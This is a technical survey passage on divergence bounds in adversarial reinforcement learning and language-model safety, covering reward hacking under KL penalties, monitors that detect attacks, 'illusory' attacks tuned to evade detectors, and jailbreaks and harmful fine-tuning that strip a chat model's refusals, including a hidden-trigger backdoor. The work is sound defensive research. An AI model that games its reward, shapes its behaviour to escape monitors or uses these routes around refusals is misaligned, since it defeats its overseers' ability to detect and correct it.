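Kwa and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, with language models in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to score highly on it. A KL penalty keeps the trained model near the base model it started from. Even without an attacker, this training favors answers that the reward model overrates, within a limited divergence. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no divergence from the base model, yet are no more useful than it. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper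 limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although those of the larger model on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. So a KL penalty probably did restrain these models, but the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, as they acknowledge. A bounded reward rules out the infinite case but not the 175-point example above, which needs only one large finite loss.

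### Capping the probability ratio

A limit on the probability ratio (the Rényi divergence of infinite order) directly restricts how much an attack can raise the probability of a rare, disastrous action. The next table shows what three limits allow for an action whose probability without the attack is one in a million. Each limit is set so that an attack can raise an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3.

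| Limit on the attacker | Highest attacked probability |
|---|---|
| No action more than 3 times as likely | 0.000003 |
| KL(attacked‖clean) at most 0.154 nats | 0.0175 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.2 | 0.200001 |

The KL budget lies between the other two. Under the ratio limit, the expected loss from any set of harmful actions can at most triple, however rare those actions are.

A quantilizer builds this limit into the agent. It samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by estimated reward, instead of always taking the highest-ranked action. Actions in that fraction keep their relative base probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the rule in closed form.

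*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator that produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output looks best. Training with a KL penalty tilts the base distribution towards high scores, in the opposite direction to the attacker's tilt. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the formula for the tilted distribution. Applying it to the three outputs with progressively weaker penalties produces these results.

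| Divergence from the base (nats) | Probability of the third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.47 | 0.054 | 0.857 |
| 0.91 | 0.232 | 0.784 |
| 2.30 | 0.690 | 0.555 |

A little optimisation helps, because it mostly favours the first output over the second. More optimisation makes the outputs worse than those of the untrained generator. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 produces the third output with probability 0.04 and reaches an acceptability of 0.88, at a divergence of 0.67 nats.

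The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting only outputs above a reward threshold also fails when errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, because average utility returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold is equivalent to shrinking q, which weakens the cap. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states, and its guarantees depend heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are. The base distribution must also be safe, since a cap of 3 still allows a disaster that has probability 0.1 under the base distribution to reach probability 0.3.

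### An adversary who alters rewards

Training with a KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀ has a second interpretation, in which the agent hedges against a hostile change of its rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes it hedges against. Let w be the weight of the penalty, so that the agent maximises its average reward minus w · KL(π‖π₀). For any policy π, this penalised objective equals the lowest average reward that an imaginary adversary can leave the agent, if the adversary may replace each reward r(a) by r(a) − Δr(a) under the condition

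Σₐ π₀(a|s) · exp(Δr(a)/w) ≤ 1.

The worst change in this set is Δr(a) = w · ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), which lowers the reward of actions the agent favours more than the reference policy does and raises the reward of the others.

One example from the literature has two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8 and a reference policy that picks each half the time. With w = 1, the trained policy chooses the first action with probability 0.574. The worst adversary subtracts 0.139 from the first reward and adds 0.161 to the second, making both equal to 0.961, which is also the value of the agent's penalised objective. Any other change the adversary is allowed to make leaves the agent with an expected reward of at least 0.961. Without interference, an agent that always took the first action would get 1.1, compared with 0.972 for the trained agent. But the adversary could reduce that agent's reward from 1.1 to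 0.407.

The condition forces the adversary to compensate for lowering one reward by raising the other. Lowering the first reward by 0.3 and leaving the second alone gives a sum of 1.17, which isn't allowed, so the adversary would also have to raise the second by at least 0.43. A smaller weight shrinks the set of allowed changes. With w = 0.1, the adversary can't lower either reward by more than 0.069, and the guaranteed value rises to 1.036.

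An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform policy only by a constant, but that constant shifts the set of rewards the policy is robust to. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this shift is why the plots in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) suggest that stronger regularisation can hurt robustness to rewards, while their analysis using KL divergence finds the opposite.

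This adversary does not alter the agent's observations. The guarantee assumes that the agent acts in state s with the probabilities π(·|s), but a false observation ŝ makes it act with π(·|ŝ) instead. A penalty on divergence from π₀ therefore cannot replace a penalty on the largest divergence that a false observation can cause.

### Soft limits on false observations

The tilt also works on observations. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a distribution p(ŝ|s) of ordinary sensor noise, such as a Gaussian, and charge the attacker for diverging from it. If the charge is τ per nat of KL divergence, the best attack shows each observation with a probability proportional to

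p(ŝ|s) · exp(−(average Q under π(·|ŝ))/τ).

Suppose the car's sensor gives the correct reading of thirty metres nine times out of ten and a false reading of thirty-five metres otherwise. The expected returns after the two readings are 2.5 and −2.5. At τ = 4, the attacker raises the probability of the false reading from 0.1 to 0.28, and the worst-case value is 1.61, compared with an ordinary average of 2.0. The training method uses this worst-case value in the recursion for Q, so the agent learns how much continuing interference would reduce its return. Training needs no attacked episodes and can reuse old experience.

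The exact distribution cannot be computed for a neural network, so the program draws 64 noisy observations from p and picks one at random, with weights that favour harmful ones. A particular kind of reading can be chosen only if it is among the 64 draws, so no reading becomes more than 64 times as likely as under ordinary noise. A misreading that occurs once in a million draws will therefore hardly ever appear in training, although the exact distribution could make it common.

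On four simulated robots, SAC agents trained this way at τ = 4 did at least as well as SAC agents with a divergence penalty, as long as the attacker's τ was 4 or more. In Hopper they did worse against attackers with a τ of 1 or less, which are stronger than the one they trained against. A second method mixes ordinary errors with the single worst observation in B(s). Under strong attacks it did at least as well as the divergence penalty in HalfCheetah and Ant, and slightly worse in Walker2d, where allowed perturbations are small. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that simply keeping behaviour steady works better there.

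### Replaced actions

Another way to limit the attacker is to let it choose the agent's action, but only some of the time. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) train an agent alongside an adversary that takes over each decision with probability α. The attacked policy is (1 − α)π + απ̄, where π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the adversary's. In a variant, the agent always executes a weighted average of the two actions, like a robot working against a constant force.

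*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that an adversary who replaces the agent's action with probability α moves the policy by at most α in total variation. KL(clean‖attacked) is then at most ln(1/(1 − α)), or 0.105 nats at α = 0.1. KL(attacked‖clean) has no limit, because the adversary may choose an action that the agent never takes. Training against this adversary therefore exposes the agent to rare disasters, provided the adversary finds them.

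The agent that plans for takeovers always has a deterministic optimal policy, unlike an agent in a state-adversarial MDP. When actions are averaged, the best policy may have to be random.

Tessler and colleagues added both adversaries to DDPG and tuned the settings on Hopper, where α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for takeovers. With α = 0.1, both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most of the simulated tasks, even without disturbances. Takeovers helped partly by making the agent explore, because the adversary's interventions led it into new situations. On the inverted pendulum, the takeover version did worse than the undefended agent, perhaps because an adversary with that much control makes balancing the pole impossible. The researchers tested the agents by changing the robots' mass and replacing some actions with random ones, so the results are only weak evidence of how the agents would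 do against an attacker who learns to cause harm.

### Divergence balls around the dynamics

A divergence budget can also limit the adversary in a robust MDP. A common version allows every transition distribution P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ δ, where P₀ is the designer's model, and applies this limit separately to each state and action. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) credits such sets to Iyengar and to Wiesemann and colleagues. The solution is the same tilt, applied to next states instead of actions. The adversary shifts probability toward next states with lower values, and the worst-case expected value of the next state is the maximum over τ of −τ · ln E[exp(−V(s′)/τ)] − τδ.

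The exponential formula predates this use. Howard and Matheson studied decision processes with exponential utility in 1972, as *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) recounts. A decision-maker with such a utility dislikes risk. For large τ, −τ · ln E[exp(−V/τ)] is about the mean of V minus its variance divided by 2τ. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves that this risk aversion is equivalent to facing an adversary who is penalized for each nat by which the dynamics diverge from the model, so caution about chance leads to the same policy as caution about a wrong model.

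These balls have the same weakness with rare events, and also a problem with data. A transition with a probability of one in a million has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 100,000 samples. If it is absent, a model estimated from those samples gives it probability zero, and the ball around that model excludes it. The ball around the true model would let the adversary raise its probability to 1.75 per cent at δ = 0.154. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which studies how much data such methods need, therefore defines the smallest non-zero transition probability as a separate quantity. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares KL balls with other sets, including one in which, with a fixed probability, an arbitrary transition replaces the normal one. That set is the counterpart for dynamics of Tessler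 and colleagues' takeovers.

### What KL and entropy penalties leave unprotected

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty can make an agent robust to changed rewards, but *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that no bonus or penalty that ignores the reward can reproduce the worst-case return over a set of dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics can't affect the return, so the bonus or penalty must be zero. If it doesn't depend on the reward, it must then be zero for all other rewards too. The paper also proves that for any strength of an entropy bonus there are environments where it worsens the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount, because the bonus doesn't favour safe routes over variable ones.

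An entropy bonus can still help in practice, depending on what it makes random. A policy-entropy bonus makes the agent vary its actions, usually along a single route, while a state-entropy bonus rewards it for spreading its visits over many states, and so over several routes. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents in an empty grid and then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with a state-entropy bonus reached the goal much more often than those with only a policy-entropy bonus or none. A similar test with a simulated robot arm pushing a puck gave the same result. When many small obstacles were scattered over the grid, both bonuses helped, policy entropy slightly more. State entropy helped less when it was estimated from few episodes, but the return in the unblocked environment didn't show this loss.

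Recent experiments on language models mostly concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on scores from another language model. The researchers tried KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar in every case.

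A penalty for diverging from the reference policy can preserve a fault that policy already has. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which a program checks the model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Staying close to the reference policy limits how much the probability of exploiting these errors can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with the same kind of training that reduced hacking below its starting level without relying on the penalty. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

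Some researchers propose alternatives to the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats KL control as a last resort that limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing it, and argues for correcting the reward itself. It also notes that some large training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalising the gradient of the reward to steer training towards policies for which the reward model is accurate. The theory supporting this method applies only under narrow conditions, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* lists as continuous actions, a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, and a true reward that changes only gradually with the action.

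## Estimating how soon an attack could be noticed

An attacker may keep to a divergence budget to escape notice. How long this works depends on how much evidence of an attack each observation provides. In 1951, Kullback and Leibler introduced their divergence as a measure of the average information per observation for distinguishing one statistical hypothesis from another. A defender can use it to estimate how many actions a monitor must observe before it can raise a reliable alarm.

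### Adding up log-ratios

A monitor that has the true state, the clean policy π and the attacked policy π̂ can add ln(π̂(a|s)/π(a|s)) to a running total after each action and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. For the car whose probability of braking falls from 0.9 to 0.7 under attack, each acceleration adds 1.099 to the total and each braking action subtracts 0.251.

A threshold of ln(1/α) keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, however long the monitor runs. Without an attack, the ratio of the two probabilities averages 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) = 1, so the running product of the ratios behaves like a gambler's money over a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with one pound, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever holding a thousand pounds. For a false-alarm probability of at most one in a thousand,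 the threshold is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

During an attack, the total rises by an average of KL(attacked‖clean) per action, so the expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by that divergence. For the car, this is 6.91/0.154, or about 45 actions. The true average is between 45 and 52 because the last acceleration usually takes the total past the threshold.

At 0.01 nats per action, the delay before the alarm is about 690 actions on average. An attack produces this divergence if it shifts the mean of a Gaussian steering policy by 0.14σ. In that case, the delay has a standard deviation of about 370 actions, and one attack in twenty goes undetected for more than 1,400 actions.

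A car 30 metres from a wall may reach it before an attack can be noticed reliably. At 20 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the car makes 15 more decisions before impact. Those decisions supply 2.3 nats of evidence on average, which is enough for a false-alarm rate of about one in ten.

### The chain rule and Stein's lemma

By the chain rule, the per-step divergences add up over the states that the attacked agent visits, even though the actions in an episode depend on each other. If an attack causes a divergence of 0.154 nats in one state out of every twenty and none elsewhere, the average is 0.0077 nats per action. The alarm then comes after about 900 actions, but still after about 45 altered decisions.

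A forecast based on the clean agent's records can be wrong because the attack changes which states the agent visits. Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 nats in the clean agent's usual states, but the attacked agent spends half its time in other states, where the divergence averages 0.1 nats. The overall average is then 0.055 nats, and the delay is 126 actions instead of 690.

Stein's lemma shows that no other test could do much better over long records. Fix any acceptable probability of missing the attack, strictly between 0 and 1. With n independent observations, the lowest possible false-alarm probability then shrinks roughly as

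exp(−n · KL(attacked‖clean)).

If the probability of missing an attack is held fixed, the lowest possible false-alarm probability shrinks roughly as exp(−n · KL(attacked‖clean)), where n is the number of observations. At 0.01 nats per observation, this exponential falls to one in a thousand at n = 691. If the false-alarm probability is fixed instead, the lowest possible probability of a miss shrinks at a rate set by KL(clean‖attacked).

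The lemma applies to long records and leaves out slower-changing factors. For the steering policy, a test on 691 actions with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand catches 73 per cent of attacks. Catching 99 per cent takes about 1,470 actions.

For short attacks, Kullback and Leibler's theorem about processing data gives a limit that holds exactly. An alarm is a very coarse summary of the episode, so the divergence between the alarm's probabilities with and without an attack can't exceed the divergence for the whole episode. If an attacker alters only five of the car's decisions, the total divergence is 0.77 nats, and no monitor with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand can catch more than 18 per cent of such attacks. An actual test that raises an alarm after at least four accelerations in five decisions meets the false-alarm limit but catches only 3 per cent.

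### When the start is unknown

The running total is slow to reveal an attack if the monitor starts long before the attack does. Each clean action lowers the total by an average of 0.116 nats, so after an hour at ten actions a second it is near −4,200. An attack would then need about 27,000 actions just to bring it back to zero.

CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. A CUSUM monitor eventually raises a false alarm even without an attack, so its designer chooses an average time between false alarms. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), this time grows in proportion to eᵇ, where b is the alarm threshold, while the detection delay is about b divided by KL(attacked‖clean). Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. Tze Leung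 Lai later extended this limit to dependent observations, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work.

The next table gives the delay in actions for three divergences. Its last column ignores the constant factor in the time between false alarms.

| Nats per action | Known start, false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 | Unknown start, one false alarm per million actions |
|---|---|---|
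| 0.154 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 1,382 |
| 0.0002 | 35,000 | 69,000 |

If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a million actions take about 28 hours, and the delay in the last row is almost two hours. With a discount factor of 0.99, the general bound on lost reward is already too loose at a divergence of 0.0002 nats to rule out any amount of loss, so it can't show that an attack this slow to notice is harmless.

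Some defenders need to limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole watch. A threshold of ln(36,000 × 1,000) = 17.4 is enough to keep that chance to one in a thousand over a one-hour watch. At 0.01 nats per action, this gives a delay of about 1,740 actions. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower limit on the delay that also grows with the logarithm of the watch's length. For the steering policy, this limit is about 870 actions, half the delay with CUSUM, so some improvement on CUSUM might be possible.

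Richer signals shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that 33 measurements taken from a language model give 3.5 nats per token once it starts to hallucinate. With one false alarm per hundred tokens, Lorden's limit on the delay is then 1.3 tokens, though it is only a rough guide at such short delays.

### Attacks the monitor wasn't built for

These delays assume that the monitor is built using the exact policy the attack produces. Suppose it is built for an attack that lowers the probability of braking to 0.7, but the real attack lowers it only to 0.8. The total rises by an average of 0.019 nats per action, so the alarm takes about 370 actions instead of the 156 needed by a monitor built for the real attack. If the real attack makes the car brake more often than usual, the total falls on average and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

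When the attacked policy is unknown, a generalised likelihood-ratio test uses, at each step, whichever candidate policy best fits the recent actions. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of distributions, this test is asymptotically almost as fast as one that knows the attacked policy. Another option is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible attacks.

On short records, averaging can make a monitor raise fewer alarms. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares a monitor built for one alternative with an averaging monitor on 48 recorded streams of tool-using agents, each four tasks long. Both had a nominal false-alarm level of 5 per cent. The monitor built for one alternative raised an alarm in 31 streams, after 2.68 tasks on average, and the averaging monitor did so in 25 streams, after 2.36 tasks on average. The averaging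 monitor looks faster only because its average delay leaves out the 23 streams in which it never raised an alarm.

The formula also assumes that the agent's actions are random enough to keep the divergence finite. If the clean car always brakes and the attacked one accelerates one time in a hundred, KL(attacked‖clean) is infinite and the formula predicts a delay of zero. In fact the monitor has to wait 100 actions on average for the first acceleration, which then proves the attack.

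### A monitor that shares the agent's sensor

The most important assumption is that the monitor has the true state. Suppose it instead reads the same falsified sensor as the agent, which shows thirty-five metres when the wall is thirty metres away. The agent brakes with probability 0.7, as its policy specifies for thirty-five metres. The clean and attacked hypotheses give every action the same probability for that reading, so every log-ratio is zero. The monitor therefore cannot detect the attack from the actions, however far the attack has moved their probabilities from those for the true state.

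The evidence then has to come from how observations follow one another. Suppose the car covers two metres per tick and the last genuine reading was thirty-two metres. The next should be about thirty. If a monitor's predictions have a standard deviation of one metre, a reading of thirty-five would give it 12.5 nats of evidence, enough for an immediate alarm. The monitor has to be running when the jump occurs, because later readings may again fall by two metres per tick. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some camera detectors that use this principle, checking whether successive images and states form a continuous sequence.

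What the monitor needs therefore depends on where the attacker interferes.

| Attack | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Edited weights | Actions, compared with those of a clean copy of the policy |
| False observations, with a trusted second sensor | Disagreement between the two sensors |
| False observations, without a second sensor | Successive observations, compared with a model of the dynamics |
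| Replaced actions | Next states and rewards, compared with what the chosen actions should bring |

If a trusted second sensor is available, comparing its readings with those of the agent's sensor is usually quicker than waiting for the agent's actions to look odd. The actions are more useful to an outside observer who can't read the agent's sensor.

### Replaced actions

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the agent's command on its way to the machine. The agent sees the true state but not the executed command. Its choices again follow its policy, so the policy's probabilities cancel in the log-ratio and only the next states give evidence of the attack. This evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the KL divergence between the next-state distributions with and without the attack,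 averaged over the states the attacked system visits.

They also prove a bound on the lost return that depends on how much a replaced command can change the next state, not on the agent's policy. They take this as a sign that a robust policy may not always exist, in which case detecting the attack may be the better defence.

The main experiment concerned a warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. It compared attacks that reduced the agent's return by similar amounts. One attack was limited in how much it could change each order, and another in how much evidence of the attack it gave. The second took roughly three times as long to detect. A small change in a command can therefore be easy to notice, so the size of the change doesn't reliably predict how long detection will take.

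Russo and Proutiere offer defenders a way to compare policies before deployment. For a given loss of reward, a linear program estimates the lowest rate at which evidence of an attack causing that loss could accumulate. The program minimises an upper bound on this rate, so the true minimum may be lower and detection may take longer than forecast.

Rewards can shorten the delay before an attack is noticed if they depend on the executed command. If these rewards are random, they add a second divergence to the rate at which evidence accumulates. If the reward for each command is fixed, a single unexpected reward can expose the attack. A reward that the agent computes from its own intended command adds no evidence.

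### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tests whether false observations can harm an agent while still following one another plausibly. It limits KL(clean‖attacked) between the whole sequences of observations and actions that the agent experiences. If this divergence is zero, no test on those sequences can detect the attack better than guessing. Such an attack can still be harmful. In a one-step example, it cut the agent's expected return from 1 to 1/6, while an unrestricted attack cut it to 0.

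In four simulated tasks, the agent had a detector that learned the normal dynamics and fed its anomaly scores into CUSUM. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm in 3 per cent of clean episodes. Each pair of numbers gives the share of episodes with an alarm, then the agent's return. SA-RL is the learned attack from the discussion of attackers that plan ahead. Both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size.

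| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 |
| CartPole | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 |
| Hopper | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 |

The illusory attacks did about two thirds as much damage as SA-RL in three tasks and nearly as much in CartPole, so the attacker gave up fairly little damage to avoid this detector. But the researchers had adjusted the attacks to the detector's sensitivity, and another detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, attacked episodes set off fewer alarms than clean ones, so the detector's scores did differ between the two. A monitor that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might have caught some of these attacks.

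Ten graduate students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from an unattacked example. They marked 34.2 per cent of the clean videos, 81.4 per cent of those under SA-RL and 83.3 per cent of those under another standard attack, but only 32.4 per cent of those under an illusory attack. With so few participants and CartPole clips of only ten frames, the study can't show that people never notice illusory attacks. The students were also poor monitors of the standard attacks. If their verdicts were independent, each SA-RL clip would provide 0.47 nats of evidence, so reaching a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would take about 15 clips.

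Detection worked best against large perturbations, where robust training helped least. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to observations, improved results under attack by an average of 61 per cent when perturbations were small, but by only 15 per cent when they were four times as large. SA-RL was easiest to detect at the larger size. A defender can therefore train the agent to withstand small perturbations and use a monitor to detect large ones, although illusory attacks make the monitor less effective.

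### Attackers who have to learn the dynamics

The attackers in these tests had access to the environment's exact dynamics. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who has to learn them by eavesdropping, and an agent that has only a learned value function. Their monitor computes

Q(s,a) − reward − γV(s′)

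at every step and averages the result separately for each state and action. With accurate values and no attack, each average tends to zero. A large average suggests that the observed next states come from the attacker's imperfect model.

The method separates attacks from normal operation only if the agent's Q-values are accurate enough. With γ = 0.9 and an error of up to 0.5 in Q, the alarm threshold is 0.95. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed only if the attacker's errors shift the expected value by more than 1.9 for every state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the agent's learning time has to grow in proportion to the time the attacker spends learning by eavesdropping.

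In a countermeasure from earlier work on control systems, the agent adds a small private random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. Genuine observations should reflect that signal. An attacker who replays old recordings can't reproduce the watermark's effect, so the monitor can check for that effect even when the recorded observations look normal.

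## Measuring attacks on language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The environment only appends that token to the text. An attacker can alter the prompt, write the opening of the model's answer, or change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chooses.

When the attacker alters the prompt, the plain request x corresponds to the true state and the altered prompt x̃ to the false observation. Prompts have no margin of error to suggest a perturbation set, as sensors do, so someone has to decide which prompts should get the same answer. For example, a jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The model should refuse both versions. If two prompts contain different requests,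 a large divergence between the answers is not a sign of an attack.

### From one token to a whole answer

If the plain prompt x leads to "I cannot help" and the altered prompt x̃ leads to "Sure, here is", the distributions for the fourth token will differ mainly because the three tokens before it differ. To isolate the effect of the prompt, one feeds the model the same answer y after each prompt and compares π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) with π(·|x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) at every position t. *Speedbumps* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow down text generation, measures KL(clean‖attacked) with the same preceding output in both cases. For an attack on the weights, the prompt and answer stay fixed and only the model changes.

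By the chain rule, the divergence between whole answers is the sum over positions of the average per-token divergence. The average is taken over answers sampled from the clean model for KL(clean‖attacked) and from the attacked model for KL(attacked‖clean). Per-token divergences on a fixed text from another source still show where the two distributions differ, but their sum isn't generally the divergence between whole answers.

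Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request begins with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, and a jailbreak lowers this to 1 per cent. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, that token contributes 0.98 × ln 99 = 4.50 nats to the divergence. If the later tokens keep the same probabilities given the text before them, they add nothing, so the total is 4.50 nats, but the mean over an answer of 200 tokens is only 0.023. An attack that changed the probabilities of two synonyms from 50 per cent each to 60 and 40 per cent at every token would have almost the same mean, 0.020, and do no harm. Longer answers lower the mean further, although the jailbreak is just as successful. A report should therefore give the total and show how it is spread over the positions.

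The result also depends on whether the answers are sampled under the plain prompt or the jailbreak. Suppose that after a compliant opening, the model breaks off and refuses with probability 0.9 under the plain prompt but only 0.1 under the jailbreak. The divergence at that point is 1.76 nats. It adds only 0.018 nats to KL(clean‖attacked), because the clean model rarely gives a compliant opening, but 1.74 to KL(attacked‖clean). The totals are 4.52 and 6.24 nats respectively, and only KL(attacked‖clean) gives much weight to the model's lost ability to refuse after it has started to comply.

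### The first few tokens

Real models resemble the refusal example. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, with their base models. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then measured the divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

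Two further tests support the view that safety training mostly changed how answers begin. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model gave harmful answers in 42.1 per cent of cases when the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for it, and in 57.0 per cent when they wrote the first forty.

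Fine-tuning can quickly undo the refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 87.9 per cent in six gradient steps. They sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and computed KL(fine-tuned‖original) at each position, so these per-token values add up to a whole-answer divergence. The divergence was again largest at the start of the answer.

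They then tested a training loss that holds the early tokens in place. At each position it multiplies the ordinary gradient by

2 / (1 + exp(β · ln(π_new/π_old))),

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to the training token. The factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the new model moves towards the training example. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If the new model makes a token 7.4 times as likely as the old one did, the gradient falls to 4 per cent of its normal size at β = 2, but only to 90 per cent at β = 0.1.

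The table gives their results for the Llama chat model as percentages of harmful answers and, for the harmless datasets, as task scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful, standard loss | Harmful, constrained loss | Task score, standard | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Hidden trigger phrase, when present | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
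| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint lowered performance only slightly on summaries and database queries, and more on mathematics. It suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but an attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect of safety training to later tokens. They trained the chat model on answers that begin with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turn into a refusal, mixed with ordinary answers to harmless requests. The divergence from the base model on later tokens rose, which is the desired result here because it shows that safety training now affects those tokens. With five harmful tokens already written, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. A judge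 preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. Against suffixes found by an automated search, the share of harmful answers fell less, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, and fine-tuning on harmful data still undid the safety training.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for a later training method. It measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the paper's method and 3.3 with standard preference training.

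### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training applies the idea of the divergence penalty for robots to prompts, by teaching a model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. BCT first has the original model answer the plain prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the altered prompt, using the standard cross-entropy loss.

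The loss contains a KL divergence. Averaged over answers y from the original model π₀,

average of −ln π(y|x̃) = entropy of π₀(·|x) + KL(π₀(·|x)‖π(·|x̃)).

The original model is frozen, so its entropy is constant, and lowering the loss lowers KL(clean‖attacked) for the whole answer. In the refusal example, the loss starts at 4.559 nats, of which 0.056 is entropy and 4.503 is divergence. This relationship isn't exact in practice, because Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbreak, which tilts the target slightly towards refusal.

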